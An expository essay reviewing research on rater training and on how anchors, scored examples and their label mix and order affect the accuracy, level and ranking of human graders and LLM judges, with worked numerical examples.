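*The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) found something similar. The training improved three measures of how accurately raters judge who is better overall, which parts of the job people do best, and who is good at what. Stamoulis does not list an improvement in the fourth usual measure, elevation, which compares the rater's average score with the experts' average. So the training may help raters like Omar, who misjudge particular replies, more than raters like Ruth. That would be odd, since Ruth's mistake looks much easier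 to correct, and a single thesis is weak evidence.

Bernardin and Buckley also advised trainers to look for raters with unusual standards, who should benefit most from training. Stamoulis tested this too, but did not find the expected difference in accuracy between these raters and the rest.

Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, proposed that the training gives people a shared mental picture of good and bad performance, which then guides what they notice and remember. In his experiment, trained raters rated more accurately. Cotten studied this mental picture directly, using a form of training that covers part of Bernardin and Buckley's procedure. She first had 130 business students list things that good and bad professors do. She then trained other people on what makes a good professor, but presented some of the behaviours the students considered bad as good, citing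 educational research that did not exist. The trained group still moved its idea of a good professor towards the taught one more than the untrained group did.

If people can learn an invented standard this easily, high agreement after training mainly shows that the raters have learned what the trainer taught, and it can't show that the trainer was right. If a panel wrongly decides that omissions don't count as harm, good training will lead Ruth to adopt Omar's view.

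It's also hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the examples. Frame-of-reference training combines definitions, examples, practice, feedback and discussion, and most studies compare it with no training or a different kind of training. Some of the parts may not be necessary. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 essay raters to train either in a group or at their own pace, with individual talks with a trainer. He expected the raters trained in a group to do better because they could learn from one another, but when everyone scored the same 50 essays, the two sets of raters were about equally accurate. Over 99% of scores were within a point of the experts' scores, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't attribute all of that accuracy to the training.

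Frame-of-reference training doesn't always help. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive the training or no training, then had them assess trainees' stitching and knot tying. The training had no significant effect. Perhaps surgeons already agree on what a good knot looks like, leaving little for the training to add. The trial was also small and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

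### Training that teaches a habit

Before frame-of-reference training, the usual approach was to warn raters about common mistakes such as leniency and halo, the tendency to give someone similar scores on everything because of a general impression. This rater error training reduced both, so for decades researchers assumed it made ratings more accurate. According to Stamoulis, only three published studies had tested that assumption by 1981, and none found an improvement. In one of them, by Bernardin and Earl Pence in 1980, accuracy fell in some cases.

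The likely reason is that raters learned a new habit of giving lower and more spread-out scores, whether or not the people they were rating deserved them. Some employees are good at everything, and a rater determined to avoid the halo effect will invent a weakness for them.

The same thing could happen to Omar. If a trainer tells him only that he is too lenient, he may start taking a point off everything. His scores for replies A to E would drop to 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3, against agreed scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. He would no longer look lenient, but his mean absolute error would double from 0.6 to 1.2. The trainer would help him more by showing him reply A with its agreed score of 2 and explaining what he missed.

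This is a case against one kind of training, and Bernardin and Buckley made their proposal partly in response to that training. Cotten describes a 1984 experiment by McIntyre and Smith in which frame-of-reference training produced more accurate ratings than the other kind. But anchors could teach a bad habit too. If most of the examples in a set have low scores, raters may learn that low scores are normal, even if every score is correct.

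### When people copy the examples

Anchors can also teach raters things nobody meant to teach. The clearest evidence comes from crowdworkers who wrote test questions for language models. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions researchers gave these workers for 14 datasets. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a single wording pattern, such as "How long did...". The same patterns appeared in 60.5% of the questions the workers wrote.

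The patterns might just be the natural way to ask such questions, so the team also ran a small experiment. Ten participants wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. In the task about how long events last, 68% of the questions written with examples used "how long", compared with 38% of those written without. In the other task, 32% of the questions written with examples asked "What is the name", compared with 8% without. The examples narrowed what people wrote, though "how long" was already common without them.

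More examples did not reliably solve the problem. In five of the datasets, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions, and four of those five had more examples than average.

These workers were writing questions, not grading, so applying the finding to raters is an inference. Writers who run short of ideas can copy an example, which raters can't do because they judge something that already exists. But if every anchor with a 5 ends by advising the user to see a doctor, Ruth may still start taking points off safe replies that don't. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of raters anchors with the same scores, and including that advice in all the top anchors for one group but only half of them for the other.

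A qualifying test might not reveal the problem. Parmar and colleagues trained language models only on questions that followed the patterns. On average, a smaller model scored 55.9 out of 100 on test questions with the same patterns, but 42.2 on the rest. Testing it only on familiar wording would have made it look better than it was. Similarly, if the qualifying papers come from the same pile as the anchors, and the good ones all end with advice to see a doctor, Ruth can pass without anyone noticing that she has learned to look for that advice.

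Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a large and varied pool of examples. That is good advice for people who write questions, because they don't have to agree with one another. Graders do have to agree, and they may end up with different scales if they study different anchors. It is probably better to give all graders the same varied set of anchors, as ETS advises.

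## Setting the level of scores versus ranking the answers

A grader can learn from an anchor how high to score, which is all Ruth needs to correct her strictness. Graders can also learn from anchors what makes one answer better than another, but this is harder because they have to compare at least two anchors, work out why one scored higher, and look for the same quality in new answers. An LLM judge that ignored the text of its anchors and used only their scores could still set its own scores at roughly the right level, but it would be no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

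### Anchors for physics essays

A study from Durham University's physics department, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, measured the two effects separately. It used 60 scripts, each with five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics and the history of electricity. Students wrote some of the essays and AI systems wrote others. Five people familiar with the course marked every script out of 100 without knowing who had written it.

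The researchers used five scripts as anchors, at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the average human mark. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 then marked the other 55. The models marked them first blind, then with the guidance the human markers had used, and finally with both the guidance and the anchors. The guidance lists course content and ideas an essay might include.

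| | Mean mark | Spread (standard deviation) | Average error | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.84 | 0.054 |
| Models, blind | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.42 | 0.088 |
| Models with guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.86 | −0.044 |
| Models with guidance and anchors | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.16 | 0.034 |

The last two columns compare the average of the five models' marks with the average of the five human marks, except in the top row, where they compare one human marker with another.

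The anchors worked very well for setting the level of scores. The written guidance raised the mean by only 1.2 marks, and the anchors added another 10.4. The prompts told the models to be strict about what earns credit, which may partly explain why they started so low. Without anchors, accuracy depended heavily on the model, with Grok's blind marks off by 9.6 on average and Gemini's by 25.1. With anchors, every model's error was between 3.0 and 5.9.

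However, no model's ranking of the scripts had a correlation with the human ranking that was reliably different from zero, with or without anchors.

### What a low error is worth

The models' marks differed from the average of five human markers by an average of 3.16 marks out of 100, while two human markers differed from each other by 6.84. The models had an easier target, because the average of five markers is steadier than any one marker's opinion. If the markers' errors are independent and about equally large, the typical distance between one marker and the five-person average is 6.84 × √(0.8/2), or about 4.3 marks, which is still larger than the models' error.

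The anchors' marks, converted to a scale of 100, were 61, 65, 67, 68 and 71. Because the anchors sit at known percentiles of the average human marks, half of the scripts must have fallen between about 65 and 68. A grader that gave every script 67, the mark of the middle anchor, without reading any of them would have had an average error of roughly 2.4. That is lower than the error of any of the five models, even though this grader can't tell one script from another.

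A low error therefore means little until we know the error from giving every answer the same mark. This comparison is quick to calculate and most useful when the human marks are close together, as they were here. Quadratic weighted kappa includes a similar check because it corrects for chance, and it rose only from 0.019 to 0.066 when the models got the anchors.

Suppose the department gives a prize to every script with a mark above 70. If the overall level of the marks is right but their order is random, the department will give about the right number of prizes to the wrong students.

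The bunching also helps to explain why the models' marks became so narrowly spread. The models' spread was 4.3 and the human spread was 6.1, but the human figure is for individual markers' scores, while the anchors gave average marks. Averaging the scores of people who disagree pulls the marks towards the middle. Going by the anchors, the average human marks had a standard deviation of only about 3, so the models spread their marks more widely than their examples suggested.

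### When the markers don't agree on the order

The study can't show that the models ranked the essays badly, because the human markers barely agreed with each other on the order. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, and the researchers call the essay task a weak instrument for ranking.

Averaging five markers removes some of the noise, and a standard formula says how much. If two markers correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* markers is:

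reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With five markers and a correlation of 0.054, the reliability of the average is 0.27 / 1.216, or 0.22. The highest correlation a grader could expect with this average is the square root of its reliability, or 0.47, even if the grader knew the true quality of every script. With only 55 scripts, the margin of error is about 0.26 either way, so a fairly good grader, with an expected correlation of 0.24, would usually be impossible to distinguish from one who marked at random.

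The figure of 0.054 is uncertain enough that the true agreement between markers could be zero, in which case there would be no shared human ranking for the models to match. Perhaps the scripts were all about equally good, or each marker valued something different.

The same problem affects the anchors. A reliability of 0.22 means about a fifth of the variation in the average marks reflects differences that a new group of markers would also see. The top and bottom anchors were 10 marks apart, but a new group would probably put them only about 2 marks apart. The third and fourth anchors differed by a single mark, which could easily be chance. Even a careful reader couldn't have learned much from these five scripts about what makes a good essay, so this was not a fair test of whether anchors can teach that.

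The models were applying some consistent standard. When the researchers ran DeepSeek six times on the essays without anchors, its rankings correlated with one another at 0.82 blind and 0.85 with the guidance, but their correlation with the human ranking averaged 0.15 and −0.03. Part of that standard may have been a bias against AI-written text, because the models generally gave AI-written essays lower marks than student essays, while the human markers gave both about the same. It's unclear whether the rest of DeepSeek's ranking was sensible.

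### Tests with a firmer standard

Other researchers have compared models' marks with human marks that are probably more dependable. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Each assignment had only one final mark, but earlier studies of British degree marking found correlations between markers of 0.47 to 0.93. The models saw no scored essays, yet GPT-5.4's ranking of the Cambridge assignments correlated at 0.67 with the human ranking. The highest correlations at Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan were 0.46 and 0.43. Models can evidently rank essays somewhat as humans do without any anchors.

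Corsi and colleagues also tried telling the models how common each grade was, again without showing them any essays. This reduced the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. GPT was already too harsh, and the information lowered its marks by another 0.9 without making them more accurate. Grade frequencies alone can therefore raise or lower a model's marks, though not always in the right direction. The Durham study would have been more informative with a similar condition, in which the models got the five marks but not the five scripts. If the mean had still jumped by 10 marks, the text of the anchors would have contributed hardly anything to the change.

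A study from outside grading comes close to separating the two effects. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how well each question in an English reading test separates stronger students from weaker ones. The correct values come from real students' answers, so they don't depend on markers' opinions. The questions belong to four levels of difficulty, and those at the easier levels separate students better on average. For each question, the team gave three models four example questions from the same level, with their correct values.

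| Model | Correlation across all questions | Correlation within a level | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 → 0.263 | 0.103 → 0.038 | 0.154 → 0.141 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.140 → 0.176 | 0.053 → −0.012 | 0.193 → 0.144 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.043 → 0.231 | 0.025 → 0.010 | 0.211 → 0.140 |

Each cell gives the result without examples, then the average result with four examples. The root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, fell for every model, but none of them got better at ranking questions within a level. As at Durham, a constant prediction would have done well. Predicting the average of the correct values every time would have given an error equal to their standard deviation, 0.133, which is lower than any error in the table.

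The first column shows how rank correlation can mislead. The correlation improved a lot, even though the models had only learned that some levels have higher values than others. The same could happen to a judge that grades a mixture of coding and medical replies. If its anchors show that coding replies tend to score higher, its overall rank correlation could go up while the judge remained useless at comparing two medical replies.

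Chen and colleagues' task is very hard for models, which could barely rank answers within a level to begin with. Examples may help more when a judge can already rank answers to some extent. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score school essays separately on criteria such as organisation and word choice. They then added three scored essays (one high, one medium and one low) and some extra context to the rubric. They measured agreement on order with Kendall's tau, roughly the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For one essay question, tau rose on all five criteria, for example from 0.45 to 0.55 on word choice.

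This is the best sign so far that examples can improve a judge's ranking, but the extra context may account for some of the improvement. The same changes did not help the other model, Llama 3.1 70B, on two of the criteria and made its ranking worse on the other three.

Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, found almost the reverse of the Durham result. They asked models to rate 2,780 medical and life science articles from one to four stars, with and without four example articles, one for each rating. The examples improved the rank correlation with Thelwall's own ratings in six of ten comparisons, and with the average official rating of each article's department in nine of ten. But they didn't lower the overall level of the scores, even though they included a one-star and a two-star article and the models rarely gave such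 low ratings. The Durham anchors all had marks close to 67, which gave the models a narrow range to aim for, while examples spread evenly from one to four stars don't favour any rating.

Thelwall and Mohammadi call their evidence weak and doubt that the models learned much from the examples. They averaged five ratings for each article, usually with a different set of examples for each rating. Varied prompts produce more varied ratings, and averaging those may give a finer ranking whatever the examples contain. Irrelevant text that changed from run to run might have helped just as much, which an experiment could easily test.

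### Wrong reference answers

The researchers at Durham also tested the effect of putting false reference answers in the prompt. Reference answers, unlike anchors, have no scores, and a false one misleads the grader about physics. They didn't try the equivalent for anchors, which would be to add 20 marks to each anchor's score and so mislead the grader about the level of scores.

The test used 1,151 questions from school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. The five models marked the same answers first without a solution, then with the correct solution, then with a false one. The team used DeepSeek to make the false solutions by adding errors to the correct ones, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or making it ten times too large.

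| Condition | Average error, as a share of the available marks | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 12.7% | 0.849 |
| Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.885 |
| False solution | 31.6% | 0.772 |

False solutions more than doubled the error, but the order of the answers largely held. Good answers lost marks, though most of them stayed above the bad ones. Across all the answers with full human marks, the models still gave between 40% and 71% of the marks on average. A wrong answer usually doesn't match the false solution either, so it stays near the bottom. The models did sometimes disrupt the ranking by marking correct answers as wrong. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered perfect.

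The prompt told the models to mark answers by comparing them with the solution, so they were partly just following instructions. GPT-3.5's mistakes may also be easier to spot than a student's, and the researchers regard these results as an upper limit on how well the models would do in practice.

When the models were given correct solutions, the number of wrong answers that got full marks from all five fell from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that got zero from all five rose from 9 to 12. The researchers suggest that models compare answers more strictly against an explicit solution, so they reject correct answers that are rounded or worded differently.

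The models ranked these answers well even without seeing a solution. They also ranked 1,400 scientific plots well, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.91, using a one-line description of each score and no scored examples. Sensible axes and correct numbers are easy to check, and when quality is that visible, a judge may need anchors only to set the level of its scores. An essay on quantum mechanics has much less that a judge can easily check. If the judge can't rank such essays, using anchors to correct its average score will make it look far better than it is.

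### Judges that agree with each other

Agreement between judges can also improve without the ranking getting any better. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to repair rubrics without human scores. An editor model split each rubric into small criteria. Five LLM judges applied these to a sample of outputs, and the editor then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. Where possible, it also added up to two pairs of examples, each with one output that all five judges had passed and one that all five had failed.

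On SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts have rated from 1 to 5, this made the judges more consistent with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. But the judges' agreement with the experts on the order of the summaries stayed about the same. Kendall's tau was 0.501 before and 0.494 after, though a small change is possible, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 0.037 to a gain of 0.021. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and casual chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

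As a control, Han and Kim had the editor rewrite an equal number of criteria that had caused less disagreement. On SummEval, this did not change the judges' agreement with one another, but it gave a slightly higher tau with the experts, 0.516. The difference could be chance, and it is no evidence that the edits that most increase agreement among judges are the ones that bring them closer to people.

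The examples in the repaired rubrics were anchors of a sort, but their verdicts came from the judges themselves, so an example could only reinforce a mistake that all five judges shared. Shared mistakes are common, at least in essay marking. In Corsi and colleagues' study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The models also agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human markers least.

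Agreement between models is some evidence of accuracy when a question has one correct answer, because if two models give different marks, at least one must be wrong. On the school and textbook questions in the Durham study, the size of the models' disagreement correlated with the size of their error at 0.85. On the essays, the correlation was −0.28, so the models' marks were, if anything, slightly less accurate on the scripts they agreed on.

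Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find the unclear parts of a rubric, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those parts should mean. Otherwise, an editor that sees only the judges' verdicts could end a dispute by adopting Omar's rule about omissions, and all five judges would then agree on it.

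## Label mix and order of examples in a judge's prompt

Suppose a developer wants an LLM judge to decide whether chatbot replies are acceptable, and puts four graded replies in its prompt. Three have the verdict Yes because acceptable replies were easier to find. The judge may then answer Yes more often, even for bad replies. This tendency to give the most common label among the examples is called **majority-label bias**. **Recency bias** is a tendency to repeat the label of the last example or two. Both are hard to spot by reading the prompt, because every example can have the correct verdict.

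Recency bias makes a judge more likely to reject a reply that follows a rejected one, which is the opposite of the contrast effect in people.

### Early work on in-context learning

Research on both biases began with older models and simpler tasks than judging. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. They asked GPT-3 whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. In one test, a small version of GPT-3 saw three positive examples followed by one negative. It then called nearly 90% of the test sentences negative, although only half of them were, so recency bias was stronger than majority-label bias in this case. With two examples in the prompt, swapping their order lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

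The same thing happened when the model had to fill in facts. It repeated the answer from one of its four examples 50.2% of the time, when repeating was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the answers from the third and fourth examples most.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, used two positive and two negative examples, so neither label had a majority, and tried all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every sentence the same label. But no order was good for every model. One that gave 88.7% with one version of GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the next size down. The team also compared the six possible patterns of positive and negative labels and found none that worked across models, so there is no simple rule for developers to follow, such as always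 ending on a negative example.

Another early result may help explain why labels have so much influence. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models examples with random labels in place of the correct ones, and performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The examples still helped by showing the models which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out an answer. A model that makes little use of which label goes with which text could still learn that one label is more common. In line with this, the loss was even smaller when Min and colleagues drew the random labels in their true proportions instead of equal ones, though that also makes more of the labels correct by chance. The pairing of text and label still had some effect, and one model lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks when every label was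 wrong.

### A verdict as a comparison of two scores

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. For a yes/no judge, we can look at just the scores for "Yes" and "No" and subtract one from the other. A simple model of label bias splits the difference into two parts:

margin = evidence from the reply + bias from the demonstrations

The judge accepts the reply if the margin is above zero. If we ignore other tokens, the probability of Yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), which is 50% at a margin of zero.

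In an invented case, a judge grades five replies. Human graders would accept the first two, and so would the judge if the examples in its prompt added no bias. But three of those examples are labeled Yes and one is labeled No, which adds 1.0 to every margin.

| Reply | Evidence | Margin with bias | Probability of Yes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 92% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 79% | Yes |
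| 3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 65% | Yes |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 52% | Yes |
| 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 27% | No |

The judge now accepts four replies instead of two. Its probabilities still rank all five correctly, so the bias has made it more lenient without affecting its rank-order agreement. A developer who sees only the verdicts can't tell that the ranking is intact, because replies 1 and 4 both get a Yes. The bias changes verdicts on replies near the cutoff, so it changes more of them in a batch of boundary cases than in a batch of obvious passes and failures.

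Zhao and colleagues proposed **contextual calibration** to remove this kind of bias. The developer keeps the demonstrations but replaces the item at the end with a content-free input, such as "N/A". Since "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, the model should give each label a probability of 50%, and any difference from that is an estimate of the bias. In one of their prompts, the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A".

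The next step is to divide each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" and choose the label with the larger result. In the invented case, a bias of 1.0 would give "N/A" a 73% chance of Yes and a 27% chance of No. Reply 3 then gets 0.65 / 0.73 = 0.88 for Yes and 0.35 / 0.27 = 1.32 for No (using unrounded probabilities), so its verdict changes to No. For reply 2, Yes still has the larger result, 1.07 to 0.80. With only two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for Yes from 50% to 73%.

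Contextual calibration often improved accuracy a lot. With four examples, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews, where that model already scored 93.6%, it added less than a point. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results for three empty inputs because the choice of input made some difference.

Lu and colleagues found that calibration made GPT-2 much more accurate but left large differences between orders. If order only added the same amount to every margin, and calibration measured that amount exactly, the differences should have disappeared. So either "N/A" gives only a rough estimate of the bias, or order shifts the margin by different amounts for different sentences, which a single correction can't fix.

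Using "N/A" to calibrate a judge has a further problem. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method assumes an input without content should get equal probabilities. That makes sense for classifying the mood of a film review, but if a user asks about paracetamol and the chatbot answers "N/A", a good judge should reject the reply. Suppose the judge gives "N/A" a 5% chance of Yes. Contextual calibration would treat that as a strong bias towards No and lower the threshold for Yes to 5%, so the judge would accept almost any reply.

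A developer could get round this by comparing two prompts. If "N/A" gets a 5% chance of Yes with balanced demonstrations and 12% with mostly Yes demonstrations, the margin moves from −2.94 to −1.99, so the second prompt adds about 0.95, whatever the right verdict on "N/A" is. This measures only the difference between the prompts, so the developer still needs human verdicts to find out whether the balanced prompt is too strict or too lenient.

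### The same answers with different demonstrations

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether label bias affects an actual judge. A model had answered questions about short videos, and the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a verdict of Yes or No. The judge never saw the videos. The researchers used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout while they changed the four demonstrations in the judge's prompt. Two people also graded every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

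| Demonstrations | NExT-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

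With three Yes examples, the judge accepted far more answers than the human graders did. Reporting its acceptance rate as the video model's accuracy would overstate that accuracy by about 30 points on NExT-QA. With three No examples, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate.

The judge wasn't good with any of these prompts. On NExT-QA, it made 73 mistakes with mostly Yes examples and between 63 and 82 with the other sets, while accepting every answer would have produced 87. On MSVD-QA, it made 74 mistakes with the first balanced set, one more than accepting every answer would have produced. The skewed examples mainly changed which kind of mistake the judge made. With the other sets, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were roughly equal in number, which is why the acceptance rate looked accurate.

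Ahmad and colleagues conclude that label bias can raise a judge's scores but can't lower them, at least within the range they tested. They suggest, though only as an interpretation, that the judge already leans towards Yes, so Yes examples push it further, while No examples first have to cancel the lean. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three cases out of four, so there isn't much sign of a lean. Under the simple margin model, neither direction should be harder than the other, since subtracting 1.0 from every margin should turn every narrow Yes into a No. Perhaps very few answers had a narrow Yes, or perhaps the set with three No examples added hardly any bias. The researchers didn't record the margins, which could have settled this.

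The order of the examples could also have caused some of the differences between the sets. The researchers kept the order the same within each set, but the sets contain different examples, so recency bias could still have affected each set differently. For example, if the set with three No examples ended on its only Yes, recency bias could have offset some of the majority-label bias.

Only one set of examples had mostly Yes verdicts, and both datasets used it. It also had two questions about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had the reverse. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that this matters, because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between types of question. But that figure is for the questions the judge graded, and the concern is about the example questions in its prompt.

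The runs on the full NExT-QA test set provide better evidence. The judge accepted 82.2% of answers with the mostly Yes set, and between 53.6% and 57.9% with the four other sets. Ordinary variation between sets is therefore unlikely to explain the jump, and the label mix is the most likely cause. Confirming this would require several more skewed sets with the same mix of questions as the balanced ones. The study also covers only one fairly small judge.

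Ahmad and colleagues also tried prompts with a single example. Across five different examples, the judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. The answering model saw the example too, so some of this variation comes from changes in the answers. The first example they drew seemed to improve accuracy by 16.1 points over a prompt with no examples, but the average improvement across all five was 5.9 points, which could easily be chance.

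In one comparison, the two examples with a Yes verdict led to a higher average acceptance rate than the two with a No verdict, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. This fits label bias, but on NExT-QA one of the Yes examples led to a slightly lower acceptance rate than one of the No examples. With only two of each, the details of the examples could matter as much as their verdicts.

*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on assessing steps of reasoning, using examples with unbalanced labels. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label, so a judge that always gives the more common verdict gets only 50%. The paper's own method turns the examples into numbers and passes them to a separate prediction model. This method scored 14.5 points higher than ordinary few-shot prompting with the same examples, averaged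 over five tasks and four language models. The examples evidently contained useful information that few-shot prompting didn't use. The study didn't include a version with balanced labels, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from majority-label bias.

### Judges that give scores

Examples can influence a judge in more ways when it gives scores instead of verdicts. Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, tested their influence on models that are now old. Six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 72 English essays by language learners, using 118 prompts. One prompt had no examples, and the others had one to three essays that experts had rated high, medium or low. Yoshida used every combination and order of ratings, with three sets of essays for each.

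Yoshida then used regression on the prompts with three examples to separate the effect of how often each rating appeared from the effect of which rating came last. The last rating mattered more. In the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, ending the examples with a low-rated essay instead of a high-rated one lowered scores by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, going by the published coefficients. The difference was about 0.06 points in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the two later versions of GPT-4 showed no clear difference.

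How often a rating appeared had a smaller effect, and its direction varied. More low-rated examples led to slightly lower scores in the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, as majority-label bias would predict, but to higher scores in the January 2024 version. The higher scores look more like the contrast effect in people, but they might also be due to the particular essays in the prompts, since there were only three sets for each combination. In GPT-4, the number of examples with each rating had no clear effect on the scores.

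A prompt that biased the model's scores sometimes improved its agreement with the experts. Without examples, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored essays too high, and putting a low-scoring essay last among the examples improved its quadratic weighted kappa. The November 2023 version scored essays too low without examples, and the same ordering reduced its agreement. A developer who chose the order that worked best for the first version and kept it when the model changed would have made the second version's scores even lower.

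More recent evidence also points to recency bias in judges that assign grades. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.3 70B grade essays from Austrian school-leaving exams. The model first graded example essays, receiving the correct grade after each one. It then graded the real essays too harshly when the examples had run from best to worst, and too generously when they had run from worst to best.

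Mixing up the order of the examples made the model do worse on both the good and the bad essays. The researchers settled on ordering them from best to worst because this gave the most stable results, but they don't publish figures for the different orders. The judge graded poorly with or without examples. It matched the human's final grade 25.7% of the time when given a top, a middling and a failed essay as examples, compared with 20.8% without examples.

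A score in the prompt can influence a judge even when it isn't attached to a worked example. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), adding information about a previous score to the prompt lowered the scores given by seven of eight models. Some of the drop may come from wording that presented the task as a revision of earlier work, rather than from the previous score itself.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to the strongest current models. Yoshida's comparison suggests that better models are less sensitive, but *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that reordering the examples still changed the results of Google's Gemini models on 32% to 54% of coding problems, compared with at most 0.5% of maths problems. It suggests that this is because a maths problem has one correct answer, while many different programs can do the same job. Grading a chatbot reply from 1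 to 5 may be closer to the coding case, since a 3 and a 4 are often both defensible, but the figures may not carry over from writing code to judging.

### Judges that compare two answers

A judge that picks the better of two answers can favour an answer because it comes first or second, though the judge has no severity in the usual sense. In *LCES* (2025), the small model Mistral-7B changed its verdict on 51.4% of essay pairs when the essays swapped places. Larger models such as GPT-4o were more consistent.

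The usual remedy is to show the answers in several orders and combine the results. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with judges that picked the most factual answer from a list. Combining results from seven orders raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 86.0% to 91.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.3% to 89.7%. Even recent models therefore make some mistakes that depend on the order of the answers.

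These studies changed the order of the answers, not of the demonstrations. In a pairwise prompt, the demonstrations are labeled "first" or "second", so if the first answer wins in three of four examples, majority-label bias could lead the judge to pick the first answer more often. Swapping the answers in one of those three examples, along with its label, would fix the imbalance without new examples. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test pairwise or graded judges, so it's still unknown whether either kind shows the same jump.

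### Balancing the labels and averaging over draws

The easiest remedy is to use equal numbers of each label. Ahmad and colleagues point out that people often choose good answers as examples, which fills the prompt with Yes verdicts, and they know of no judge in their field whose developers have checked for this. Some developers do balance their examples. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 graded biology answers with five positive and five negative examples in the prompt.

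Equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples can make sense even when the real replies are far from evenly split, because developers often use a judge to find out how many replies are unsafe. If they put the expected rate into the prompt, the judge may simply return that rate, even if the chatbot has become much worse. A prompt with four examples also can't represent a rate of 5%. The drawback is that balanced examples could make the judge flag too many replies. If only 5% of replies are unsafe, the judge should require stronger evidence before it calls one unsafe. Ahmad and colleagues' results don't show which mix is better, because their human graders accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of the answers, so a balanced prompt was also close to the true mix.

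Balancing the labels doesn't remove recency bias, because one label still has to come last. A developer could run the judge twice, reversing the order of the examples the second time, and average the scores or the probabilities of Yes. If the last label is Yes in one run and No in the other, some of the recency bias should cancel. This doubles the number of runs, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that order can matter for reasons other than which label comes last, so several random orders would be safer than two.

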